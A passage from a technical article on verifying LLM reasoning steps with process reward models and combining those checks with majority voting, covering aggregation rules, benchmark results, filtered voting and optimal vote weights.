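| B: like A, but step 10 scores 0.05 | fail | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| C: 3 steps at 0.90 | pass | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The product ranks C first, even though every step of A has a better score, because each extra step multiplies the result by another number below 1. The minimum takes no account of length and ranks A first. The mean barely reflects B's bad step and ranks B above C, and the last-step rule gives A and B the same score.

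The last-step rule can still be the best choice, depending on how the PRM was trained. A PRM trained on sampled continuations estimates the chance that the chain will end in the right answer. Its estimate at the last step takes the whole chain into account, so multiplying the estimates from every step would count the same risk of error repeatedly. For such PRMs, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best. The product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a language-model judge.

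They also found that four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of chains. That step usually states the answer, so taking the minimum score from these PRMs often means grading the answer rather than the reasoning.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that the mean worked best for selecting chains to train a solver. The trained solver was more accurate with the mean than with the minimum (50.9%) or the sum (50.6%). The suggested reason is that one badly scored step has less effect on the mean. This helps when the bad score is probably the verifier's mistake, but not when the step is wrong and the conclusion depends on it.

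### What the strict rule does to long chains

Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. A sound chain of 20 steps passes only if all 20 escape a false alarm, which has probability

$$(1-0.02)^{20} = 0.668$$

The strict rule therefore rejects 33% of sound 20-step chains and 64% of sound 50-step chains. To keep 95% of sound 20-step chains, the verifier would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per step.

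In practice, false alarms are probably not independent. If they cluster in a few chains, for example those in an unusual style, the other sound chains are less likely to be rejected. With 20 steps and a 2% false-alarm rate per step, the share of sound chains rejected is between 2%, if false alarms always hit every step of a chain at once, and 40%, if no chain ever gets more than one.

Now suppose exactly one step is wrong. Let $c$ be the verifier's catch rate for single steps and $f$ its false alarm rate. The chain passes only if the verifier misses the bad step and raises no false alarm on the other $n-1$:

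$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-c)(1-f)^{n-1}$$

With a catch rate of 70%, a false alarm rate of 2% and 20 steps, a chain with one wrong step passes with probability 0.3 × 0.681, or about 20%. The strict rule therefore catches 80% of these chains, more than the verifier's catch rate for single steps. The extra 10 points come from chains in which the verifier misses the real error but flags a sound step.

A sound chain passes with probability $(1-f)^n$. Dividing this by the probability for the flawed chain gives

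$$\frac{(1-f)^n}{(1-c)(1-f)^{n-1}} = \frac{1-f}{1-c}$$

which is 3.3 in the example. The length has dropped out. Long chains pass less often, but a sound chain keeps the same advantage over one with a single bad step.

False alarms on steps therefore reduce the number of accepted chains far more than they reduce the share of those chains that are sound. Suppose 60% of the chains are sound and the rest have one bad step each. The strict rule accepts 48% of all chains, and 83% of those are sound. Without false alarms it would accept 72%, and 83% of those would still be sound. Only catching more of the bad steps would raise that share by much.

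With $k$ bad steps, the chance of passing is $(1-c)^k(1-f)^{n-k}$, so chains with many errors should almost never pass. This again assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent, but a verifier that accepts a false step may well accept the steps built on it.

The solver's errors add up in the same way. In a study by Pandit and colleagues, graders marked more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps on olympiad problems as correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct at every step.

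### How well verifiers find the first faulty step

On ProcessBench, a verifier must name the first faulty step or state that there is none. If $a$ is its accuracy on flawed chains and $b$ its accuracy on sound ones, its score is their harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A verifier that accepts every chain scores zero because it misjudges every flawed chain, even though it judges every sound one correctly. A verifier also fails on a flawed chain if it identifies the wrong step as the error.

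*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test built from 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Hard2Verify (Pandit and colleagues) covers recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. The table gives first-error scores, with extended reasoning switched on for the last three models.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
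| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 | – |

The 72-billion-parameter PRM, one of the two from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, is close to the best general models on ProcessBench but scores less than half as high on the other two tests. Its training data came from mathematics, which may explain the drop in science and logic, but not the drop on Hard2Verify, which is also mathematics. The solutions in Hard2Verify came from much stronger models, and their mistakes are harder to see. A high score on ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will work on harder problems or other subjects.

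GPT-5 scored 69.7 on Hard2Verify when Pandit and colleagues asked it to find the first error. It scored 89.5 when they applied the strict rule to its verdicts on every step and compared the results with human verdicts on whole solutions. It's easier to recognize that a solution is flawed than to say where, and a system that only discards flawed chains doesn't need the location.

Chains with a right answer and a faulty step matter most for combining checks with votes, because a vote on answers can't expose them. In ProcessBench, a faulty step appears in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of its four problem sets. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested eleven PRMs on such chains. Their 72-billion-parameter model located the error in 58% of them, and a smaller version did so in 54%. The other nine were all below 40%.

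### The tendency to pass flawed steps

Verifiers with low scores usually fail by approving wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues found that, from the strongest to the weakest models on Hard2Verify, the share of wrong steps caught fell towards zero while the share of correct steps passed rose towards 100%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise finds that detecting errors is generally harder than recognizing sound solutions.

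The balance between missing faulty steps and flagging sound ones differs between kinds of verifier. On the flawed chains in LSR-Ben, the four best PRMs missed the first faulty step 53% of the time and flagged an earlier, sound step 23% of the time. For the four best general models, without extended reasoning, the figures were 27% and 29%. GPT-5.5 flagged a sound step too early most often, in 42% of flawed chains.

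*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces the PRMs' leniency to their training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the chains are correct throughout, because one wrong step makes the whole chain incorrect. A PRM that learns from each step separately can do well by favouring "correct". On PRMBench, a test made by inserting errors into correct solutions, the smaller PRM from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues passed 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of flawed ones. By contrast, GenPRM-7B, a verifier that writes critiques, caught 74% of the flawed steps but passed only 52% of the correct ones.

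Agrawal and colleagues argue that passing flawed chains does more damage than rejecting sound ones. If a system returns one of the chains its verifier passes, the probability that this chain is sound approaches the verifier's precision as the number of chains grows. If half of all chains are sound and the verifier passes every one of them along with 30% of the flawed ones, the limit is 77%, and more sampling can't raise it. A verifier that passes no flawed chains but rejects some sound ones has a limit of 100%, though it needs more chains to approach it. The contrast is weaker for real verifiers, which make both kinds of mistake. If the verifier in the example also rejected half of the sound chains, the limit would fall to 62.5%.

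Their remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of candidate next steps that follow the same earlier steps, one right and one wrong. If the PRM gives them the scores $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma(r^{+}-r^{-})$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The PRM improves only by scoring the right step higher than the wrong one, so calling everything correct no longer helps. To get difficult wrong examples without new labels, the researchers take a later step from the same chain and present it too early. Such a step may be true, but nothing yet supports it.

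On PRMBench, PRISM raised the catch rate from 31% to 53%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from under 5% to almost 13%. If errors are independent, these rates make a sound chain 1.9 times as likely to pass the strict rule as a chain with one bad step, up from 1.4 times. But the share of sound 20-step chains that pass drops from 39% to 7%. Using PRISM with the strict rule on long chains would require lowering the threshold at which a step fails, which would lose some of the gain in catch rate.

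## Discarding chains with a failed step, then voting

The strict rule passes or fails each chain, so the simplest way to combine it with voting is to discard the chains that fail and count the answers of the rest. In 2023, Ling and colleagues built such a system, which they named Unanimity-Plurality Voting, with GPT-3.5 as both solver and verifier. Its scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the researchers published unusually detailed figures on what their filter removed, and we can see from them how a filter can make a vote worse.

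### Unanimity-Plurality Voting

Step checks are easier if the chain states what each step relies on. In Natural Program, the format that Ling and colleagues designed, the model first lists the facts in the question as numbered premises. It then writes numbered steps, each of which cites the premises and earlier steps it uses. One worked example in the prompt is usually enough to get GPT-3.5 to write this way. Their poster has a short example about a park that has 53 maple trees and will have 64 after some planting. Slightly reworded, the chain is:

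1. The park has 53 maple trees now.
2. It will have 64 after the planting.
3. Workers are planting some maple trees.
4. Question: how many are they planting?
5. (by 1 and 2) 64 − 53 = 11.
6. (by 4 and 5) They are planting 11 trees.

To check line 5, the verifier receives lines 1 and 2, the subtraction, and an instruction to double-check it and finish with "yes" or "no". It doesn't receive the rest of the chain.

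The full method nests three rules:

1. Sample three verdicts on each step and take the majority.
2. Pass a chain only if all its steps pass.
3. Sample ten chains and return the most common answer among those that pass.

If $V(S_i)$ is 1 when chain $i$ passes and 0 when it fails, the result is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{10} V(S_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

which is the self-consistency formula with one extra factor.

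"Unanimity" in the name means that every step in a chain must pass verification. The ten chains don't have to agree with each other. If only one of them passes, the system returns its answer, even if the other nine all agreed on a different one.

Most of the model calls are checks. Ten chains of five steps need 150 verdicts, compared with ten calls to write the chains, although each check is short.

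### Checking a step against its own premises

Ling and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as a verifier on six datasets, using 100 chains from each. Human annotators had judged half of the chains sound and half flawed. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

| What the verifier received | Sound chains passed | Flawed chains caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
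| One step, with all premises and earlier steps | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step, with only the premises it needs | 85% | 54% | 69% |

Random guessing would average 50%. When GPT-3.5 checked a whole chain at once, it approved nearly everything. When it checked one step at a time, it caught far more errors but also failed a third of the sound chains. Removing the irrelevant premises improved both figures, and Ling and colleagues suggest that irrelevant statements distract the model. The result in the last row also depends on including a worked example of a check in the prompt. Without one, the average was only 53%.

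The averages hide large differences between datasets. On GSM8K, the verifier passed 84% of sound chains and caught 84% of flawed ones. On Last Letters, a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, it caught only 6% of flawed chains. The researchers hypothesize that each step in that task depends on all the earlier ones, so there is little to leave out when checking a step.

Restricting the premises can also make the verifier reject a correct calculation. In one GSM8K chain, GPT-3.5 had to work out April's rainfall from March's 0.81 inches and a difference of 0.35. It correctly computed 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the premise about the difference, so the verifier had no source for 0.81 and rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as a real flaw because they want chains with correct citations, but discarding the chain also removes a correct answer from the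 vote, which is a drawback when only the answer matters.

Chains don't have to be written in a special format for this kind of check. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, took ordinary chains and had a model identify afterwards which earlier steps each step relied on. GPT-4o's accuracy at labeling the steps of GSM8K chains rose from 68.5% when it was given the full context to 79.8% when it was given only each step's premises.

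That gain overstates the benefit to a filter. One label marks steps that are valid in themselves but rest on an earlier mistake, and a program assigns it by following the premise links. This label doesn't help the strict rule, which already discards the chain because of the earlier mistake. For the original mistakes in GSM8K chains with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%, while that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 61% to 75%.

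Showing the model only the premises often increased false alarms too. On GSM8K chains with right answers, the same Llama model labeled 98.6% of steps correctly with the full context and 94.7% with only the premises. If its errors are independent, the share of sound eight-step chains that pass the strict rule falls from 89% to 65%. But sound chains go from 2.5 to 3.8 times as likely to pass as chains with one bad step. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on these steps fell from 92% to 65%, and at that rate only about 3% of sound eight-step chains would pass.

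### Sounder chains, fewer right answers

Ling and colleagues compared three ways of answering, each with ten chains per question:

| Dataset | Plain vote, ordinary chains | Plain vote, Natural Program | Filtered vote, Natural Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.62% | 87.05% | 86.01% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 70.18% | 70.34% | 69.49% |
| MATH | 35.93% | 36.75% | 36.48% |
| AddSub (simple sums) | 92.36% | 93.67% | 93.54% |
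| Date questions | 69.97% | 72.49% | 71.45% |
| Last Letters | 81.60% | 92.98% | 92.60% |

The format raised accuracy on five of the six datasets, and the filter then lowered it on all six. The drops are small, at most 1.04 points, but the filter also multiplied the number of model calls.

To find out why, Ling and colleagues looked more closely at GSM8K. On 91.6% of the problems, the correct answer was more than two votes ahead of or behind the most popular wrong answer, so the filter was unlikely to change the outcome. The other 8.4% were close votes. In those, 49.4% of the chains had the right answer, and the filter removed 46.2% of them. It removed only 40.6% of the chains with wrong answers. The share of right answers among the survivors was therefore

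$$\frac{0.494 \times 0.538}{0.494 \times 0.538 + 0.506 \times 0.594} \approx 0.47$$

or slightly lower than before.

The same filter clearly improved the reasoning, though it made the final answers slightly less accurate. Among right-answer chains, 76.3% of those it removed had faulty reasoning and 78.0% of those it kept had sound reasoning, so the sound share rose from about 53% before filtering to 78% afterwards. If every wrong-answer chain counts as flawed, sound chains rose from 26% of all chains to 37%.

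The lost accuracy can't be explained only by the removal of chains that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the main cause Ling and colleagues give. Their figures imply that in these close votes the verifier caught about 75% of the flawed chains with right answers but only 41% of the chains with wrong answers. If it had caught 75% of both, the share of right answers would have risen to 68%, even with the same right-answer chains removed. The researchers also expect accuracy to improve once the filter removes more of the wrong-answer chains.

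They don't explain why the two catch rates differ so much, but one of their examples suggests a reason. Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then receives 27 pennies and later 19 more, and the problem is to find how many pennies she has. GPT-3.5 converted the quarters into 250 pennies and included them in the total. Each later step followed from that misreading, and the verifier, which is the same model, didn't flag the error. A missing citation is easier to spot than a misread question, and it does less harm to the answer. Close votes may also be an unfavorable sample, since they select for questions on which GPT-3.5 finds the wrong answer plausible.

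### When a filter helps the vote

Let $g$ and $g'$ be the shares of chains with the right answer before and after filtering, and let $s_r$ and $s_w$ be the shares of right-answer and wrong-answer chains that pass. Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by $s_r/s_w$:

$$\frac{g'}{1-g'} = \frac{s_r}{s_w} \cdot \frac{g}{1-g}$$

The filter raises the share of right answers only if right-answer chains pass more often than wrong-answer chains. In the close votes on GSM8K, the pass rate was 0.538 for right-answer chains and 0.594 for wrong-answer chains, a ratio of 0.91.

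This condition is weaker than it may look. Suppose a share $u$ of the right-answer chains are sound, every wrong-answer chain is flawed, and the verifier has a false alarm rate $f$ for whole chains and the same catch rate $c$ for all flawed ones. Then

$$s_r - s_w = u(1-f) + (1-u)(1-c) - (1-c) = u(c-f)$$

which is positive whenever the verifier flags flawed chains more often than sound ones and at least some right-answer chains are sound. Throwing out lucky chains doesn't change this. For a verifier that does better than chance on soundness, the filter can lower the share of right answers only if it is worse at catching flawed chains with wrong answers than flawed chains with right ones, as GPT-3.5 was.

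A higher share of right answers doesn't guarantee a better vote, though, because the right answer has to beat each wrong answer separately. It beats a particular wrong answer after filtering if

$$\frac{\text{pass rate of right-answer chains}}{\text{pass rate of chains with that wrong answer}} > \frac{\text{votes for the wrong answer}}{\text{votes for the right answer}}$$

Some made-up results for ten chains show the possible outcomes. The counts are for the right answer, the main wrong answer and one other wrong answer, in that order.

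| Votes before | Survivors | Winner before | Winner after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 1 | 3, 2, 0 | wrong | right |
| 4, 5, 1 | 3, 4, 0 | wrong | wrong |
| 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 0 | right | wrong |

In the first row, the right-answer chains pass 75% of the time and the main wrong answer's chains 40%. The ratio of these pass rates is 1.9, enough to overturn a 5-to-4 vote for the wrong answer, which takes a ratio above 1.25. In the second row, the share of right answers rises from 40% to 43%, but the main wrong answer still wins because its chains pass 80% of the time. In the third row, discarding chains does harm because three of the five right-answer chains contain a slip that didn't affect the answer, while three of the four wrong ones share a misreading that the verifier accepts.

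A filter should therefore be judged by how many voting results it corrects and how many it makes wrong. Vaidya and colleagues report both numbers for their program that checks causal reasoning. Across 576 sets of chains, it replaced 197 wrong plurality answers with valid ones and 54 valid answers with wrong ones. The program selects a single chain rather than holding a second vote, but the same two counts can be used to judge a filter.

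Discarding chains also leaves fewer to vote. In the earlier two-answer example, where each chain is right 60% of the time, a vote over ten chains is right 73% of the time, with ties broken at random, and a vote over five is right 68% of the time. A filter that discards half of the ten chains without regard to quality therefore lowers accuracy by five points. To improve on a vote over all the chains, a filter has to more than make up for the lost votes.

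### Filters that run a program

Programs can check solutions without relying on a language model to judge each step. *Not All Votes Count!* (2024) introduces PROVE, which compares each solution with the output of a corresponding Python program, discards those that disagree, and votes over the rest. PROVE beat plain voting for 13 small open models on all seven mathematics tests. On GSM8K, for instance, it raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from 65.7% to 73.0%.

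The condition above suggests why this works. A chain with the right answer survives if its program is also right, but a chain with a wrong answer survives only if its program produces the same wrong number. Random arithmetic errors will rarely match. A misread question can still get through, since the program may repeat the misreading.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) achieves a larger gain on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. The solver model drafts a plan in ordinary language and turns it into a program that encodes the puzzle's rules. A logic solver then tests which answer options fit. The system does this 20 times per question and keeps a program only if exactly one option fits, because a multiple-choice question has one correct option. It then takes a vote among the remaining programs' answers.

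With GPT-4, this filter raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. Without the filter, increasing the sample from 10 to 20 programs improved the vote's accuracy by less than a point. With GPT-4o, filtering gave higher accuracy with fewer tokens. Five filtered attempts scored 64% using about 31,000 tokens per question, while 20 ordinary chains scored 38% using about 40,000.

Unlike a step verifier, this filter never discards a program that picks out only the correct option. But it checks only whether the program as a whole gives a well-defined result, so a program can misstate a rule of the puzzle and still pass by leaving exactly one option. For 16 of the 230 questions, all of GPT-4's programs that passed were wrong. The filter would also be unsuitable for questions with several valid answers, because it would reject a program that correctly found all of them.

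On three easier logic tests, where GPT-4 already scored above 98% with the unfiltered vote, the filter changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. With newer models, the filter has less room to improve accuracy even on the law school puzzles. One ordinary chain from Kimi K2.5 was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 95.4% for ten filtered attempts.

### When no chain survives

If each chain on a question passes with probability $s$, all $m$ of them fail with probability

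$$(1-s)^m$$

If each chain passes independently with probability $s$, the chance that none of ten chains passes is 11% when $s$ is 0.2 and 60% when $s$ is 0.05. Sampling more chains lowers this chance, but when $s$ is 0.05 it takes 45 chains to bring it down to about 10%.

If every chain is discarded, the system needs a rule for what to return. Ling and colleagues propose the answer "unknown", and another option is to fall back on an unchecked chain. Ni and colleagues tried both. With GPT-4o, all 20 programs failed on 24 of the 230 questions. Accuracy was 78.0% when those questions were counted as wrong and 82.8% when they were answered with an ordinary chain.

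The extra 4.8 points amount to about 11 questions, so the fallback was right a little under half the time. On the questions where at least one program survived, the filtered vote was right 87% of the time. With GPT-4, the fallback was right on only about a quarter of the questions it answered. A fallback therefore produces more right answers but makes the average answer less reliable, unless the system marks which answers came from unchecked chains. Giving doubtful chains a smaller vote instead of none can also avoid the problem.

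### Discarding too much

How many chains to discard is a separate choice from how to rank them. *Deep Think with Confidence* tests this with a filter based on the model's own token probabilities, which doesn't check any steps. From 512 chains, it kept those whose last 2,048 tokens had the highest confidence, and weighted their votes by that confidence. On a 2025 contest of 30 problems, the results were:

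| Model | Plain vote | Keeping 90% of chains | Keeping 10% of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The mild filter had almost no effect. The severe one greatly helped the weaker model and hurt the stronger one. But four points on this contest is only about one problem, and on another contest the severe filter raised gpt-oss-120b from 97.0% to 99.9%. The paper warns that keeping very few chains is risky if the model is biased, since the most confident chains may share the same error. A user can't tell from a single question whether the severe filter will help or hurt.

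A simpler alternative to strict step checks is to spend the same computing budget on more votes. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that rewrites an answer as a series of justified steps and accepts it only if language-model judges approve every step. The system can try up to three answers per question but never votes among them. On 100 graduate-level science questions, run three times, it accepted an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 56.3% of the solver's first answers.

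A plain vote did nearly as well. The researchers sampled eight chains per question, which used about as many output tokens as the filter, and accepted an answer only if enough chains agreed. At the same answer rate of 35%, 82.9% of the accepted answers were right. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test can't show which method is better. A vote over 30 chains, using about 1.6 times the total tokens, answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right. Ling and colleagues found that ten chains did worse with a filter than without one, even though their comparison favored the filter by not counting the computation used for the checks.

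A chain can also be rejected without a judge finding a mistake. In a separate run by Gupta and colleagues, 88 of 100 questions ran to completion, and in 52 of those the system stopped because it never wrote the steps in a valid form, so no judge checked them. A filter like this selects partly for arguments that are easy to rewrite in that form.

When judges rejected something, the most common issue they raised was a hidden premise, which accounted for 44% of all issues. This is the same problem as the missing citation in the rainfall chain. The system can repair a rejected step by adding a premise, such as a convention about units. Of the answers accepted without added premises, 52 of 54 were right, compared with 40 of 51 that needed them. The two groups may contain different questions, so this doesn't prove that the added premises caused the errors, but it suggests treating answers that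 needed them with more caution.

Passing every step check is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it may seem. Gupta and colleagues gave the accepted chains to outside language models that didn't have the answer key. Almost 88% of these chains had the right answer, but the outside models approved only 61% to 68% of them, depending on how the researchers combined the verdicts. Some of the rejections may be mistaken, because no human checked the disagreements and the outside models received a shortened version of each chain.

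### Route-Verify-Vote keeps its chains

Some systems with similar names don't filter chains. *Route-Verify-Vote* (Xiao, 2026) describes an entry in a reasoning contest where each question has four options and any combination of them may be correct. The system first selects one of eight prompts based on the question's subject. The prompt contains instructions for setting up the problem, for example as a seating plan or a set of equations for times, and then judging each option against the stated constraints. This judgment is the "verify" stage, and the model makes it within the chain, before giving its answer.

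The vote then counts every chain with a readable, non-empty answer. Each run produced such an answer for all but 9 to 14 of the 1,000 questions. A chain still counts if it fails the self-check or if the check itself goes wrong. Checking can therefore only change a chain's answer, whereas in Unanimity-Plurality Voting it changes which chains count.

Single chains averaged 70.7% accuracy, a vote over 16 reached 74.6%, and a vote over 32 reached 75.9%. Xiao then added chains, up to 512, only where the top two answers were fewer than 12 votes apart. This used an average of 63 chains per question and reached 77.3%, the same accuracy as sampling 512 for every question. Adding a second model for three subjects raised the score to 79.4%, but Xiao chose those subjects using feedback from the test. All of these comparisons keep the self-check, so they measure the effect of voting and extra sampling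 but not the effect of the checking.

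## Weighting votes by step scores

A filter gives each chain a full vote or none. Step scores allow something in between, because a doubtful chain can count for less without disappearing. Let $R_i$ be the score of chain $i$, computed from its step scores by a rule such as the product or the minimum. A weighted vote adds up the scores behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

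$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Weighted voting is the same as the plain vote if every score is 1, and the same as the filtered vote if passing chains score 1 and failing chains score 0. The main alternative is best-of-n selection, which returns the highest-scoring chain's answer regardless of how many other chains reach it.

A single inflated score can make best-of-n choose the wrong answer. Suppose nine chains with the right answer score 0.8 each and one with a wrong answer scores 0.95. Best-of-n returns the wrong answer, while the weighted vote returns the right one by 7.2 to 0.95. Sampling more chains makes the problem worse. If 1% of chains are wrong but get a nearly perfect score, the chance of drawing at least one is about 10% with ten chains and 63% with a hundred.

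### Early weighted votes

*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiVeRSe, a system that votes this way. It samples 100 chains per question, 20 from each of five prompts, and a small verifier estimates the probability that each chain's answer is right. In one GSM8K problem, Mark spends $5,400 on packs of magic cards and finds cards worth $6,500. The plain vote gave his profit as $6,500. One chain with that answer had step scores between 0.64 and 0.72 until the last step, which left out the cost and scored 0.41. The chain scored 0.62 overall, compared with 0.91 for a chain that subtracted the cost and got $1,100. With these scores as weights, $6,500 needs about one and a half times as many chains as $1,100 to win.

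With OpenAI's code-davinci-002 as the solver, the plain vote scored 80.0% on GSM8K, the weighted vote 82.3%, and best-of-n with the same verifier only 65.9%. A verifier that is poor at picking one chain can therefore still improve a vote, because its mistakes on individual chains partly cancel when the scores for each answer are added up.

Training the verifier on step labels made little difference to accuracy. In chains that reached a wrong answer, Li and colleagues labeled a step as faulty if no chain with the right answer contained an equivalent step, and they labeled every later step as faulty too. Adding these labels raised GSM8K accuracy from 68.9% to 70.2% with one solver but lowered it from 82.3% to 81.5% with code-davinci-002.

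Later results differ on whether voting helps when the verifier is good. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced PRM800K, reported that best-of-n with its PRM clearly beat the plain vote, by a margin that widened with more chains. Weighted voting did not noticeably improve on best-of-n. In one of *Math-Shepherd*'s comparisons, switching from best-of-n to the weighted vote lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 87.1% to 86.3% but raised it on the harder MATH problems from 37.3% to 38.3%. The paper suggests that votes can dilute the scores of a verifier that is already strong on a task. By contrast, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes two PRMs that did worse than the plain vote under best-of-n but better when their scores weighted the votes.

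*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) tests a weighted vote without training a verifier. Falcon-40B, an open model, writes the chains and then judges whether each step is relevant and whether it contradicts earlier steps. On mathematics problems it also extracts the calculations so that a program can check them. The system samples each verdict several times and averages the results. For each type of check, it combines the scores of $n$ steps with the geometric mean:

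$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right)^{1/n}$$

The geometric mean of the step scores is the product rule without its penalty for length. A chain of 20 steps that each score 0.98 gets 0.98 overall, which drops to 0.84 if one step scores 0.05 instead. The final weight also includes the probability the model assigns to the text of each step.

These weights beat the plain vote on the same sets of chains in 78 of 81 comparisons across nine datasets, though the paper describes the improvement as slight. The relevance and consistency scores correlated only weakly with human judgments, so this result is further evidence that a noisy verifier can improve voting.

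### The best weight for a chain

A weakness of using raw scores as weights is that a bad chain still adds to its answer's total. Suppose eight chains with a score of 0.3 back a wrong answer and two chains with a score of 0.9 back the right one. The wrong answer wins 2.4 to 1.8, even though the scores imply that each chain behind it is probably wrong.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived the weights that pick the most probable answer. Their proof needs several assumptions:

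- Before any chain is sampled, all $A$ candidate answers are equally likely to be correct.
- Given the correct answer, the chains are independent. Each is right with probability $g$, and each of the $A-1$ wrong answers has the same probability, $(1-g)/(A-1)$.
- A chain's score depends only on whether that chain is right. Let $f_1(R)$ be the probability of score $R$ for a right chain and $f_0(R)$ the probability for a wrong one.

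If $a$ is the correct answer, the probability of the observed answers and scores is

$$\prod_{i:\,a_i=a} g\,f_1(R_i) \;\times \prod_{i:\,a_i\neq a} \frac{1-g}{A-1}\,f_0(R_i)$$

Now divide this by the product of $\frac{1-g}{A-1}f_0(R_i)$ over all the chains. That product is the same whichever answer is correct, so dividing by it doesn't change which answer comes out ahead. The factors for chains that disagree with $a$ cancel. Taking the logarithm turns what remains into a sum over the chains that back $a$, and each contributes the weight

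$$w_i = \log\frac{f_1(R_i)}{f_0(R_i)} + \log\frac{g\,(A-1)}{1-g}$$

The first term measures how much more often right chains get this score than wrong ones do. The second measures the solver's reliability and is the same for every chain on a question. If the verifier's scores don't distinguish right chains from wrong ones, the first term is zero and all weights are equal. The result is then the plain vote, provided that the solver is right more than $1/A$ of the time.

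The formula becomes simpler if the scores are calibrated, meaning that a share $R$ of the question's chains with score $R$ are right. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $f_1/f_0$ is then $\frac{R}{1-R}\cdot\frac{1-g}{g}$. The solver's reliability cancels, and the weight is

$$w_i = \log\frac{R_i}{1-R_i} + \log(A-1)$$

With two candidate answers, the last term is zero, so the weight is the log-odds of the score. It is positive when the score is above 0.5 and negative when the score is below 0.5. In the example, each chain scored 0.3 has a weight of −0.85 and each chain scored 0.9 has a weight of 2.20. The totals are −6.8 for the wrong answer and 4.4 for the right one, so the right answer wins.

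Centring the weights on 0.5 isn't always correct, though. With eight possible answers, the extra term is log 7, or 1.95, and the wrong answer wins by 8.8 to 8.3. If wrong chains scatter evenly over seven answers, eight of them will rarely land on the same one, so agreement among eight chains is strong evidence for their answer despite their low scores. But if the eight chains agree because they share an error, the formula gives that agreement too much weight.

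Shared errors also undermine the assumption about scores. Suppose a verifier gives a certain high score nine times as often to right chains as to wrong ones. Under the theorem, three chains with that score multiply the odds that their answer is right by 729. If all three contain the same misreading and the verifier overlooks it every time, the second and third scores add almost no evidence, and the true factor is closer to nine.

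### What fitted weights add in practice

Nobody knows $f_1$, $f_0$ and $g$ for a new question, so Kuang and colleagues estimated weights from a small set of questions with known answers. Their most successful version was

$$w(R) = \log\frac{R}{1-R} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

where $b$ is the score at which the weight is zero. They tried many values of $b$ for each pairing of solver and PRM and kept the one that gave the most accurate votes.

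The experiments covered all 35 pairings of five solvers with seven PRMs. On average, fitted weights matched ordinary weighted voting with 21.3% of the computation on MATH-500 and 37.1% on a larger set of MATH problems. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy for five of the PRMs with 112 chains per question, averaged over the solvers.

| PRM | Plain vote | Best-of-n | Raw scores as weights | Fitted weights |
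|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.3% | 59.1% | 57.3% | 59.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 53.3% | 54.2% | 56.8% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek data | 53.3% | 50.1% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral data | 53.3% | 49.4% | 53.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5, PRM800K | 53.3% | 48.3% | 54.1% | 54.0% |

Fitting the weights adds an average of 0.8 points over these rows. The saving in computation sounds much larger because ordinary weighted voting improves very slowly beyond a few dozen chains, so it needs many extra chains to match even a small gain in accuracy.

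The table also helps explain the earlier disagreement. With the best PRM, raw weights do worse than best-of-n, as *Math-Shepherd* found on GSM8K. Fitted weights do slightly better than both, which suggests that the problem was the raw scores rather than the voting. With the three weakest PRMs, best-of-n falls below the plain vote but raw weights stay above it.

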